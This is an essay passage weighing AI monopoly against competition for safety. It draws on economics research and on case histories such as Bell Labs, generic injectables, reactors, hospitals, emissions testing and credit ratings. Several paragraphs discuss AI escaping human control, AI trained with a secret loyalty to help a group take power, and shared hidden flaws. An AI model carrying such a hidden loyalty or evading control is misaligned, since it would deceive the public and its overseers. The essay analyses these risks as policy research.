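In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues tested the overall effect of competition on innovation in 311 companies listed in London, across 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and treated lower profit margins as a sign of more competition. Innovation first rose with competition and then fell, peaking at a margin of about 5%. Because innovation can also affect competition, they checked the result using changes in competition that came from government policy, such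 as Margaret Thatcher's privatizations and the European single market, and found much the same curve. Research spending followed a similar curve, but there was too little data for that result to be statistically significant.

The explanation depends on how close the firms are. In the model, each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. Level firms that compete hard earn little, so they do more research to get ahead. A firm that is behind already earns nothing, and fierce competition reduces what it would gain by catching up, so it does less research. If each step halves the cost of production and firms cannot copy each other, going from the most collusion to none raises the research rate of each level firm from 0.71 to 1.00 and lowers that of a firm that is behind from 0.52 to 0.41.

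This suggests that more competition in AI would make the three or four frontier developers work harder, at least while they are nearly level, and would discourage developers further back.

The effect of copying is less obvious. The table uses Aghion and colleagues' formulas for firms that don't collude. At a copying rate of 2, a firm that is behind and does no research would catch up in half a period on average.

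| Copying rate | Research rate of each level firm | New steps at the frontier per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

In this model, easier copying always reduces how much research each firm does when the two are level, as the shrinking-prize argument predicts. But it also brings the firms level more often, and only level firms push the frontier forward. Some copying therefore speeds up progress, and only very fast copying slows it below its starting rate. The numbers shouldn't be applied directly to AI, because the leader in the model stops its research until the other firm catches up, and frontier AI developers don't do that. But the model does show that progress can speed up even when the prize for each developer shrinks, and faster progress leaves less time to work out how to control each new system.

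### More users and more developers

Commoditization moves the gains from shareholders to users, whether or not it weakens the race. In the earlier Cournot example, the monopolist sells 15 units and makes a profit of 225, while its customers get a benefit of 112.5 beyond what they pay. At the commodity price of 10, customers buy 30 units and this benefit rises to 450, while the sellers make no profit. People also use twice as much AI, so if each unit is as risky as before, the expected harm to outsiders doubles.

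Graylin, Elisa Pereira and Erik Brynjolfsson found some evidence of these gains in a study of 51 successful business projects. The median productivity gain was 71% where AI agents did the work and passed only the difficult cases to people. The companies that used the AI kept this gain, but Graylin expects their customers to get more of it over time through lower prices. A typical project probably gains less, because the study included only successful ones.

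More worryingly, commoditization gives many more organizations access to powerful AI. Bostrom expects that if enough developers are near the frontier, at least one will be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each developer independently had a 5% chance of being that careless, the chance of at least one would be 14% with three developers, 64% with 20 and 92% with 50.

Open-weight models make careless use harder to correct. A company that runs its own model can withdraw it or add safeguards when it discovers a fault, as the firms in Choi and colleagues' theoretical model do. Once other people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back. For some dangers, that could determine whether a disaster is avoided. Bostrom imagines a destructive microorganism that is cheap to engineer and very expensive to defend against, and argues that the chance of avoiding its release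 falls as more independent actors can make it.

Bostrom doubts that many AI systems would keep each other in check, partly because systems built from the same code could all have the same flaw. Distillation may also lead to shared flaws if a model picks up the weaknesses of the one it learned from.

Bostrom also sees benefits in openness. Outside researchers can find problems that a developer has missed or prefers not to see, and a small group is less likely to end up with all the power that advanced AI brings. Developers can get some of these benefits without giving away their models. Bostrom thinks it is probably good for developers to be open about their safety methods and goals. He is much more worried about them sharing source code and research, which helps rivals catch up.

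### A shorter lead against lower stakes

If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so Bostrom expects openness to shorten the leader's head start. The leader then can't pause to work on control or adopt safety measures that make its AI worse without being overtaken. A safe system that ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one would be usable only by a developer far ahead of everyone else. Bostrom thinks most safety research would be public anyway, so more openness may not help it catch up.

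On the other hand, Bostrom writes that developers have less motive to put speed before safety if they expect to share fully in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race. Openness can therefore reduce the pressure to defend a lead, even though it also shortens that lead.

Under Armstrong and colleagues' rule for public capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, which allows a rough comparison of the two effects. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.3. If copying cuts the lead to 0.2 and enmity to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5, but if it cuts the lead to 0.1 and enmity only to 0.5, safety falls to 0.2. Commoditization therefore makes the leader more careful only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than the lead.

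As of 2026, commoditization has probably shrunk the leaders' advantage more than it has weakened the race. Followers are a few months behind, but frontier developers still spend as though first place were worth a fortune. That spending could fall if investors came to agree with Graylin about how much first place is worth, but developers and governments that want power, or want to keep AGI out of careless hands, would still have reason to race.

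## What a monopolist would do with its slack

A monopolist can afford safety that customers don't pay for, but the fourth premise requires it to buy that safety. It will do so only if it earns rent, its managers can spend that rent before shareholders claim it, and those managers want safety and know what to buy.

### Who gets the money

A high price doesn't always leave much rent. In 1966 the economist Harvey Leibenstein coined the term "X-inefficiency" for the waste that builds up inside a firm when nothing forces it to keep its costs low. The monopolist in the earlier example charged 15 and had costs of 10, which left 5 on each unit. If surplus staff and careless buying raised its costs to 13, it would have only 2 left at the same price. The safety team can become wasteful too, so each dollar of its budget achieves less.

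An AI monopolist would also have to defend its position. If open-weight models were only months behind, much of its income would go into training new models, as frontier developers' income does now. Only a company far ahead of everyone else could count on lasting rent.

Shareholders are entitled to whatever rent remains, and most of them would rather have 6 per unit without hidden safety than 5 with it. But managers make the daily decisions, and they often own little of the company. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a sample of large American companies in which 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of the shares. A chief executive who owns 5% loses only 0.05 when the company spends 1 on safety, and might accept that loss if they care even slightly about safety.

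This is a good reason to think that some monopolists would spend more on safety. But a pay rise for staff, a grander headquarters or a faster race to AGI would cost the chief executive just as little, so how managers spend the slack depends on their preferences.

### Managers protected from takeover

In 1935 the economist John Hicks suggested that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this idea by studying what managers did when it became harder to remove them.

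If managers run a company badly, its shares become cheap, and an outside investor can buy control, replace the managers and cut costs. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that made such takeovers harder to finance. A buyer who acted without the board's consent had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets.

Each law applied to companies registered in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a company registered in Delaware, which passed its law in 1988, and the other by a company registered in California, which had no such law. Both factories faced the same local economy, but only one had newly protected managers. The study used about 224,000 yearly factory records from 1976 to 1995, and a smaller survey of head offices.

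| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Production workers' wages | Up about 1% |
| Office workers' wages | Up about 4% |
| Share of factories closing or changing owner each year | Down about 2 percentage points, from 9% |
| Share of factories that are newly built or bought each year | Down about 2 percentage points, from 6.5% |
| Yearly return on capital | Down 0.8 percentage points, from 21% |

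Productivity also fell, and the companies as a whole neither grew nor shrank. These managers paid the people around them more, employed more office staff, and avoided the trouble of closing old factories or opening new ones. They mostly didn't build the empires that some theories predict managers with slack will build.

*Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* connects protection from takeover to monopoly, though the two aren't the same. It studies the same anti-takeover laws and finds that wages and overheads rose only in industries with weak competition. Where competition was strong, the laws had no significant effect on performance. So market power gives managers slack, as the argument for monopoly assumes, but these managers used it to make their own lives easier.

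Neither study measured spending on safety, and a quiet life could affect it in either direction. Managers who avoid new projects would train powerful models less often, which would leave more time for safety work. But safety also requires unpleasant decisions, such as withdrawing a faulty model or cancelling a product that hundreds of employees have spent a year building. Managers who put off closing old factories might put off these decisions too.

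AI companies may also have unusual managers. Bertrand and Mullainathan describe the average manager of an American manufacturer and accept that some managers are empire builders. Someone who has spent ten years racing to build AGI, and has just won, seems unlikely to settle for a quiet life.

### Which customers set the level of quality

A monopolist that cares only about profit will still provide some safety if its customers pay for it. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 that it may provide too little or too much. When a monopolist charges everyone the same price, it can raise that price only as far as its least committed customers will accept, so it considers what quality is worth to them. The benefit to society depends on what quality is worth to all customers.

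Suppose an AI monopolist has two customers, a hospital and a shop. Serving each one costs 10. The hospital would pay up to 26 and the shop up to 20, so the monopolist earns the most by charging both 20. Now suppose it could make the service safer at an extra cost of 1 per customer. The added safety is worth 3 to the hospital but only 0.50 to the shop. The monopolist could raise the price by only 0.50 without losing the shop, so it would earn 0.50 less on each sale. It therefore leaves the safety out, even though the two customers together value it at 3.50 and it would cost 2 in total.

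If the safety were worth 1.50 to the shop and 0.10 to the hospital, the monopolist would add it and raise the price by 1.50. This time it would provide too much safety, because adding it would cost 2 and be worth only 1.60 in total.

An AI monopolist seems more likely to provide too little safety than too much. Gertz and Kilcrease expect large businesses to care more about safety than consumers do, and the customers closest to giving up a mass-market AI service are probably casual users. The monopolist could partly solve this by selling businesses a safer version at a higher price. In a competitive market, though, the hospital could find a seller offering the safer service for not much more than the 11 it costs to provide.

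None of this helps outsiders, whose safety neither customer values. The monopolist in Choi and colleagues' model was likewise only as careful as its liability made it.

### How a telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs

The Bell System, AT&T's group of telephone companies, is probably the best example of a monopoly that paid for public goods. It did so through its research arm, Bell Labs. In the 1950s the group controlled 98% of America's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones, and made more than 90% of the country's telephone equipment, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017).

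Researchers at Bell Labs invented the transistor, the solar cell and the laser, and founded information theory, the mathematics of sending messages. In 1950 the laboratory employed 6,000 people. About a third were scientists and engineers, roughly 1% of all the scientists and engineers in the United States.

Bell funded its research through a charge, approved by state regulators, on the revenues of most of its local telephone companies (National Research Council, *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research*, 2006). Telephone customers therefore paid for the research through their bills. Regulators also limited AT&T's profit to a set return on its capital, which gave it much less reason to economize on research.

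Suppose a regulator lets a company charge enough to cover its approved costs and a fair return. If the company cuts $100 million from its research, its approved costs fall, and the regulator makes it lower its prices enough to reduce its revenue by the same amount. Its shareholders gain only what the company saves before the regulator acts. An unregulated monopolist that made the same cut would keep the $100 million.

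AT&T was therefore more like the water company in the first section than like Google in Thiel's account. It could afford research because its customers had to cover the cost, and it had little to gain from cutting research because it couldn't keep the savings. *Innovation's Golden Triangle* (2016) traces this arrangement to Theodore Vail, AT&T's president from 1907 to 1919, who used price regulation to build up the company's science.

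AT&T's monopoly also helped sustain the research. A rival free to sell calls without the research charge could have undercut AT&T, as the seller that dropped its hidden safety did in the earlier example. The group was also so large that some part of it could probably use whatever the scientists discovered. When AT&T set up the laboratory in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would help with telephones, so the company paid for many of them.

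However, Riordan (2010) writes in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* that the scientists' research had to be on topics that might help AT&T improve its products and services. An AI monopoly with the same rule would pay for research on making its models reliable, but it would have less reason to study how society could cope with the misuse of AI.

The Bell arrangement depended on both monopoly, which stopped rivals from undercutting the research charge, and regulation, which stopped shareholders from taking the money. An unregulated AI monopoly would meet only the first condition.

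### The settlement of 1956

In 1949 the American government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its equipment manufacturer. AT&T avoided the separation by agreeing in 1956 to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free to almost any company that asked. It also had to stay out of every industry other than telecommunications.

Bell had previously charged other companies 1% to 6% of their sales to use its patents. To measure what free access changed, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's, and compared the count with that for similar patents owned by others. From 1955 to 1960, the settlement raised citations of Bell's patents by 17%. Start-ups and individual inventors accounted for most of the increase. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore called the lawsuit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry.

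But telecommunications itself saw no such increase. Bell's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones from other makers, so outsiders had little to gain from improving telephone equipment.

Bell Labs kept growing after Bell gave away its patents. Its staff rose from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, and AT&T's research spending stayed at about the same share of revenue until at least 1960. Watzinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the limit on AT&T's profit. But Bell shifted its research towards telecommunications, the only industry it could still enter.

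The settlement matters because public-good safety research helps outsiders only if they can use it. Bell funded its inventions voluntarily but gave them away because the government insisted. An AI monopolist might also fund good research on controlling AI and keep the results secret, especially if publishing them would help a company trying to catch up.

### Research after the breakup

The government sued again in 1974, and in 1984 AT&T had to give up its local telephone companies. It then faced strong competition in long-distance calls. The National Research Council dates the start of the decline in Bell Labs' long-term research to this period. Research in the laboratories that succeeded Bell Labs moved closer to products, although the number of researchers grew from 1,200 in 1981 to 1,920 in 1997 before falling to 1,570 in 2001.

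Competition also brought inventions to customers much sooner. Physics Today reported that the average AT&T product lasted about 20 years in the 1950s and about six months by 1996. The monopoly could pay for surprising inventions partly because it could wait to use them until its existing equipment had earned back its cost. Such a delay could be an advantage when a product is dangerous, although it is a loss for ordinary products.

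*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates that the breakup raised American patenting in telecommunications by 19% (margin of error 7% to 31%), compared with similar technologies in which Bell had not been active. Bell's successors filed 24% fewer patents than they otherwise would have, but no fewer of the most important ones, and other companies more than made up the difference.

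Watzinger and Schnitzer may be right, and so may the National Research Council, because patents measure inventions better than they measure basic science. Some AI safety work, such as developing better tests or tools for monitoring models, is close to invention and may benefit from having more companies try it. Research on how to control systems that don't exist yet is more like the long-term science that declined at Bell Labs.

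Many other large companies have also withdrawn from science. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) finds that as they withdrew, patents used new kinds of science less often. Only a few world-class corporate laboratories survive, according to *The New Architecture of American Innovation*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business.

One possible reason is that rivals benefit from the research. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, charts how often patents cite companies' published science. The companies' own patents and their rivals' patents at first cited it at about the same rate, but by 2015 rivals' patents cited it about twice as often. The paper also describes changes in government purchasing that may have contributed to the decline, so lost market power is at most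 part of the explanation.

A monopolist has more reason than competing developers to fund safety research, even if its managers aren't generous, because it doesn't share the benefits with rivals. Suppose a new safety technique would cost 40 to develop and save the AI industry 100 in accident costs. If four equal developers share the market and can all use the technique, each saves only 25, so none of them will pay for it alone. A monopolist would save the full 100, so it would fund the technique. But this incentive applies only to accidents that cost the industry money.

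### Control over a powerful technology

Even a monopolist that spent generously on safety would have great power. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how an AI company's market power could become political power. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals might exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies could then absorb much of the economy and become closely tied to the security services. Once other businesses relied on their AI for everyday work, the companies could cut off a country's access, with much the same effect as a national strike.

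Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but very harmful outcome. The first step depends on rivals being unable to catch up. If AI becomes a commodity, a country that loses one supplier can turn to another.

The research group Forethought is also worried about coups. Its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single developer could more easily keep its best systems to itself, because it wouldn't need to sell them to compete. Such a developer could also more easily train AI with a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve the public but would help a particular person or group take power. Rival developers have the skill to discover such a loyalty and a reason to expose it.

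Alignment research could make this danger worse, because an AI that reliably obeys its developers is what a small group would need to take power. Work on detecting secret loyalties would help, but a monopolist whose leaders wanted such power would not pay for it, however much slack it had.

### One design and nobody to compare it with

If everyone relies on one company's AI, everyone is exposed to the same flaws. Suppose each new AI system has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault. If everyone uses the same system, that is also the chance that a fault affects every user. The chance that three independent systems all have one is only 0.1%, so users will almost always have a system without a serious fault to switch to.

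But the chance that at least one of the three has the fault is 27%. If a single faulty system could cause a worldwide catastrophe, three systems would be more dangerous than one. Variety therefore protects against widespread failures that people can recover from, such as a fault that shuts down hospitals' software, but not against a fault that lets one AI do irreversible harm anywhere. Variety also helps less if the systems share flaws, as Bostrom warns they might.

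A monopoly also makes it harder to find out whether a safer design is possible. If one of four developers withholds a dangerous ability and still makes a profit, the other three can't easily claim that withholding it would ruin them. Customers and regulators have no such comparison when there is only one developer.

*The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) describes how Gardiner Hubbard, a critic of Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company, compared its service with Europe's in 1883. Sending twenty words cost 25 cents in England, while ten words cost 38 cents in the United States, about three times as much per word. Without separate systems in other countries to compare with, Hubbard could not have shown that cheaper telegrams were possible.

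The Bell breakup gives some evidence that a monopoly narrows the range of ideas. Watzinger and Schnitzer counted how many of the patent office's detailed categories had new inventions each year. After the breakup, this number rose by about 9% in telecommunications, compared with similar technologies. More approaches don't guarantee safer ones, but a company that tries only one is less likely to discover that another works better, so managers who want safety may not know which approach to fund.

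### A regulator that needs the company

Because the good results at Bell depended on regulation, an AI monopoly's behaviour would depend heavily on its regulator. The 1956 settlement is not an encouraging precedent. The military relied on Bell Labs, which had worked on radar during the Second World War and later ran one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. The defence secretary wrote that separating Western Electric from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

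According to Watzinger and colleagues, the attorney general asked Bell to suggest concessions that would do it no real harm. In 1954 Bell sent a list that left the group intact, and in late 1955 the government said it was ready to settle along those lines. A congressional committee later condemned the result as an ineffective way of enforcing the law.

The government eventually broke up AT&T. William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, refused to give in when the Defense Department and the White House pressed for another settlement in the early 1980s. But the breakup came 35 years after the first lawsuit, and a delay that long could be far too long with AI.

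A government that relied on a single AI developer for its cyber defences would be in a similar position. It couldn't easily order the developer to stop, because it would have no replacement. It would also struggle to judge the developer's claims about what safety costs. With several developers, it could compare their costs and move its contracts if one broke the rules.

A choice of suppliers can also harm safety, because a government that wants fewer safeguards can threaten to take its business elsewhere. A monopolist could refuse more firmly, but this would help safety only if the company were more careful than the government, which nobody can know in advance.

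### One Western project or several

Some proposals for governing AI would merge the leading developers in the United States and its allies into a single AGI project, probably with close government involvement. Such a merger is the most serious version of the case for monopoly, because it aims to end the race between companies directly and doesn't depend on managers' generosity.

The main benefit of a merger is a longer head start. A leading American developer may be only weeks ahead of the next American one, but after a merger the nearest rival would probably be Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, so the merged project might have just enough time for the six months of extra safety work in Bostrom's example.

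Armstrong and colleagues' rule, in which the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, gives the same result. If the leader is 0.1 ahead of the next American developer and 0.4 ahead of the best Chinese one, and enmity is 0.8, its safety level is 0.125 before the merger and 0.5 afterwards.

But a national monopolist still races foreign rivals. Forethought expects that China would probably respond by merging its own developers, speeding up and trying harder to steal the American project's models. The American project might also slow down because of bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas. If China's response halved the lead to 0.2 and the rivalry between governments raised enmity to 1, the safety level would be only 0.2. That is still higher than before the merger, but if the lead fell below 0.125, safety would be lower than before.

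A long lead also helps only if the project uses it. If politicians justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to agree to a pause when one mattered most. Teams inside the project could still compete with each other. And in Polborn's model, a race between exactly two competitors can be more dangerous than one between several.

Security is just as hard to predict. A single project would have fewer computer systems to defend and the government's best specialists to defend them. Frazier favours competition but concedes that having more developers may raise the risk that criminals steal a powerful model or that someone loses control of one. But a single project would also be a more tempting target, and Forethought thinks the government could protect several companies if it chose to.

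The comparison also depends on what would happen without a merger. Merging Western companies achieves less if governments can regulate the race between them. Forethought thinks such regulation is feasible and that companies would sometimes compete to look responsible, for example by publishing safety research. If good regulation proves impossible, the case for one project becomes much stronger.

Forethought's best guess is that a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power, but Forethought stresses how uncertain this is. Part of the disagreement is about whether concentrated power or AI that escapes human control is the greater danger. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control below 10%, which it describes as lower than many others' estimates. Someone who thought that chance was 50% could accept everything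 Forethought says about coups and still prefer one project, if it would allow enough time for safety work.

An international project could end the race with China as well. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers how governments might develop AGI together. But if every major power joined, nobody outside the project would have comparable AI for resisting it or checking its claims.

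A careful design could reduce some of these dangers. A central project might be limited to training the most powerful models and testing their safety, and be required to share slightly weaker versions with private companies, which would compete to adapt and sell them. This would keep some variety and spread access to AI more widely. But these limits would last only as long as the government and the project respected them. A project that already controlled the most powerful AI might be able to ignore its own rules, because it wouldn't have to keep selling good products to survive, as a company with rivals does.

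## What other industries show

Economists have measured how safety or honesty changed in several industries when companies faced more competitors or lower profits, and the results are mixed. More competition was associated with riskier banks and less accurate credit ratings, but also with fewer deaths in English hospitals.

Four conditions explain much of the difference:

1. Can buyers see how safe the product is?
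2. Is the price free to fall?
3. Does a regulator set a floor, meaning a minimum level of safety that it enforces?
4. Does an accident also cost the firm output, for example by closing a factory?

### A true commodity with hidden quality

Generic sterile injectables come closest to the commodity AI of the original argument. These are off-patent drugs that hospitals give by injection or drip, including basic cancer drugs and antibiotics. Every maker's version has the same design, so hospitals buy the cheapest. But one maker may have a modern factory and well-trained staff while another has neither, and the hospital can't tell which is which by looking at the vial.

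In 2011, 251 medically necessary drugs ran short in the United States, and nearly three-quarters of them were sterile injectables. Janet Woodcock and Marta Wosinska of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) argued in 2013 that the main cause was a market that did not reward quality, because buyers could not observe it. According to their figures, reported in GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs* (2013), quality problems caused 56% of the 2011 shortages of sterile injectables. Of 900 generic versions that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2011, only 11 (about 1%) had a backup factory, compared with almost 20% of brand-name sterile injectables, which earn much higher margins.

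Slack, such as a backup factory, costs money every year and is useful only when something goes wrong. But brand-name and generic makers differ in more than their margins, and these figures don't compare drugs that have many competitors with drugs that have few. Drug Channels' *The FDA Updates Its View of Drug Shortages* (2013) objects that the FDA officials had no evidence that hospitals ignored quality, and doubts that many buyers still took quality for granted after years of shortages.

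Drug prices can also be low when there are few sellers. Drug Channels cites figures showing that four in ten of the drugs in shortage had one supplier or none. OHE, a health economics research group, concludes that competition between makers does not seem to be what drives prices down, because these markets are highly concentrated. It points to other causes, such as the way buyers run their tenders. Low prices then drive more makers out. A market can therefore have very few sellers, all with no money to spare, if buyers are strong enough to hold the price down. If AI followed this path, commoditization would leave a few cash-strapped suppliers, which would be worse for safety than either side of the original argument expects.

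More recent research looks at harm to patients. George Ball, who studies manufacturing quality at Indiana University, and four colleagues matched generic drugs made in India with American-made drugs that had the same active ingredient, form and route into the body. The Indian drugs had over 50% more serious adverse events, which include hospitalization, disability and death. ScienceAlert puts the difference at 54%, in a study of 2,443 drugs. Ball's *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2025) reports that the difference is concentrated in older drugs, which have the thinnest margins. Co-author John Gray told the Indianapolis Business Journal that cost competition intensifies as drugs age, and that this may compromise their quality.

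Reports of adverse events are an imperfect measure, and the study compares countries rather than degrees of competition. The FDA also inspected the two countries differently, usually giving Indian factories weeks or months of warning and American ones little or none. When it tried unannounced visits in India, the odds that a factory would get the worst possible result rose by nearly 250% compared with earlier announced visits to the same factories. Weak inspections may therefore explain as much of the harm as thin margins do.

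Buyers seem to care about the quality of these drugs once they can see it. In an unpublished experiment by Ball and others, thousands of consumers and pharmacists chose on a screen between drugs with a star rating on the label. They preferred a five-star drug from India or China to a three-star drug from the United States or Canada. People may choose differently when they have to pay, but the result suggests that buyers' lack of information is a bigger problem than indifference to quality.

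Drug shortages have continued since the problem was diagnosed. In May 2026, Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FAQ* (2026) still named low profits as a reason drug makers don't invest in modern factories or spare production lines.

### Reactors that earn nothing when they stop

American nuclear power went through a similar market change with a better result. Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulator-approved prices, but the new owners had to accept the market price, and some policymakers feared that they would cut spending on safety.

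*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that utilities sold with reactors they kept, before and after the sales. Safety improved at the sold reactors, which also generated more electricity.

Both changes could have the same cause. A reactor costs almost as much to own when it is stopped as when it is running. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day, so a safety problem that closes it for a month costs the owner nearly $29 million in sales. Hausman explains in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014) that competition therefore gives managers a reason to avoid incidents. A regulated utility could often recover its costs from customers. The same arrangement paid for Bell Labs, but it also gives a company little reason to prevent waste, because the company can't keep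 what it saves.

The improvement may not be real. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, a 2019 paper in Energy Economics, corrects several problems in the data and methods of this research. The corrections make the estimated effect of the sales much smaller, and it is no longer statistically significant when the analysis leaves out 2008 and 2009. The safer conclusion is that competition did not make the reactors noticeably more dangerous.

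Reactors also have to meet some of the strictest minimum safety standards of any industry, and this seems to make them safer. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that reactors whose operating licences took 10% longer to review went on to have about 4% fewer reportable safety events. Reviewers may have spent longer on some reactors for reasons that also affected safety, but the result holds up after controlling for many other differences.

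An unsafe drug factory may have to close too, but this threat didn't protect injectable drugs, probably because their margins were thin. When a reactor stops, its owner saves little except some fuel, so it might lose 30 on each unit of power that it would have sold for 40. A drug maker that sells a vial for 10 and spends 9 making it loses only 1. The threat of losing output, like the threat of losing a reputation, gives a firm a reason to invest in safety only if its output is profitable. This incentive can weaken even for reactors. Hausman notes that the American fleet is ageing and that some plants may have trouble staying profitable.

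### Fixed prices in English hospitals

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has tried hospital competition both with and without competition on price. In the 1990s, buyers of care within the NHS chose between hospitals and bargained over price. In *Competition and Quality*, Burgess, Gossage and Propper measured hospital quality by death rates after heart attacks. They compared places and years with more and less competition, and found that quality seemed lower where competition was stronger.

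In 2006 the government changed the rules in England so that hospitals received a fixed price for each treatment and every patient had a choice of five hospitals. Before this, local public agencies had negotiated prices and quantities with selected hospitals (NBER, *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*). *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compares hospitals in areas where competition was more and less feasible, before and after the reform, using data on 162 hospitals and about 11 million hospital stays a year. Where competition was more feasible, patients became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

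The likely explanation is that buyers in the 1990s could see a hospital's price much more easily than its death rate. Hospitals could win contracts by cutting costs in ways that buyers wouldn't notice. When prices were fixed, hospitals could attract patients only by being better, or at least seeming better.

The two studies make an unusually good pair because they cover the same health service and share an author, Carol Propper. But the reforms differed in other ways. The second let patients choose the hospital, and patients have more at stake in their own survival than an agency does. Heart attack patients also rarely choose their hospital, so their death rate reflects how well a hospital is run in general rather than the quality that patients were comparing.

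### Customers who want less safety

Fixed prices had the opposite effect on vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Private garages do the testing, and the state sets the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other test centres between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) raised the share of cars that passed by 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so one more rival leads a garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that should fail.

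Nobody watched the mechanics cheat, and garages don't choose their locations at random, so the higher pass rates could have an innocent cause. Bennett and colleagues found three patterns that make cheating more likely:

- Pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby rivals at centres that test only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and utilities. They have no customers to lose.
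- The effect came from cars built before 2001. The rules for those cars allow more of the readings to be missing, which makes a test easier to fake. For newer cars there was almost no effect.
- Garages in their first year responded about four times as strongly to each rival as established ones did.

The test fee is a small part of what a garage stands to gain. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that one common car needs over $2,200 of service and repairs a year, of which garages typically keep about half. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to come back the next year. In the reputation model, the profit on future sales keeps a seller honest, but here it gives the garage a reason to cheat, because the customer wants a lenient test and the people who breathe the fumes are not customers.

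Garages had to meet a minimum standard, but they could evade it. The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked or suspended the licences of 175 test centres.

Something similar may happen among carmakers. Researchers at Northwestern University combined data on real emissions with measures of how many close substitutes each car had. Fiercer competition was associated with more cheating, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*.

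Credit ratings have the same problem. A rating agency estimates how likely a company is to repay its debts. Investors rely on the rating, but the borrower pays for it and prefers a high one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business until a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries in which the rating agency Fitch grew at different rates. When Fitch's market share rose by 14 percentage points, the two older agencies' ratings rose by one step for about one company in five. The ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, companies with a poor ("junk") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a good one, compared with only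 2.2 times where its share was high.

Becker and Milbourn think competition among rating agencies reduced the future profits that made a reputation for accuracy worth protecting. Slow feedback weakens the incentive to protect it further, since an agency may rate a bond ten or twenty years before the borrower has to repay it.

The main doubt is whether Fitch grew fastest in industries whose ratings would have risen anyway, in which case competition is not to blame. Becker and Milbourn tried several ways to rule this out, and their estimate fell to one company in nine when they compared each company only with itself over time. Other economists still argue about this. Becker and Milbourn's study also leaves out the mortgage securities whose ratings failed badly in 2008.

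A later paper on government credit ratings, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, found mixed effects. Between 2000 and 2016, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Pressure from regulators made agencies less tempted to inflate ratings, so a regulatory floor helped even though accuracy is hard to check.

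A hospital that buys an AI diagnostic system wants it to be accurate, and competition at fixed prices would probably make it more accurate. But a user who is tired of refusals wants fewer safeguards. If AI developers could choose among competing safety auditors and pay the one they chose, they would be in the same position as companies that pay for their own credit ratings.

### Banks with less to lose

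When a bank fails, deposit insurance repays its customers, so they have little reason to ask how safe the bank is. The owners keep the profits if a gamble succeeds, while the insurer bears most of the losses if it fails. American banks had this incentive to gamble for about fifty years before it caused major problems in the early 1980s.

*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) tests one explanation for the delay. For decades, rules that limited competition had made a banking licence, or charter, valuable. A bank that failed lost its charter, so its owners took care to avoid failure. As competition grew, charters lost value and owners had less to protect.

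Suppose a bank's owners have put in capital of 5, and its charter is worth 20. They can make a bet that gains 20 half the time and loses 30 the other half, for an average loss of 5. If the bet fails, the owners lose their capital and their charter, worth 25 together, and the insurer covers the remaining 25 of the bank's loss. The owners refuse the bet because they could lose 25 but gain only 20. If competition cuts the value of the charter to 10, they could lose only 15, so they accept.

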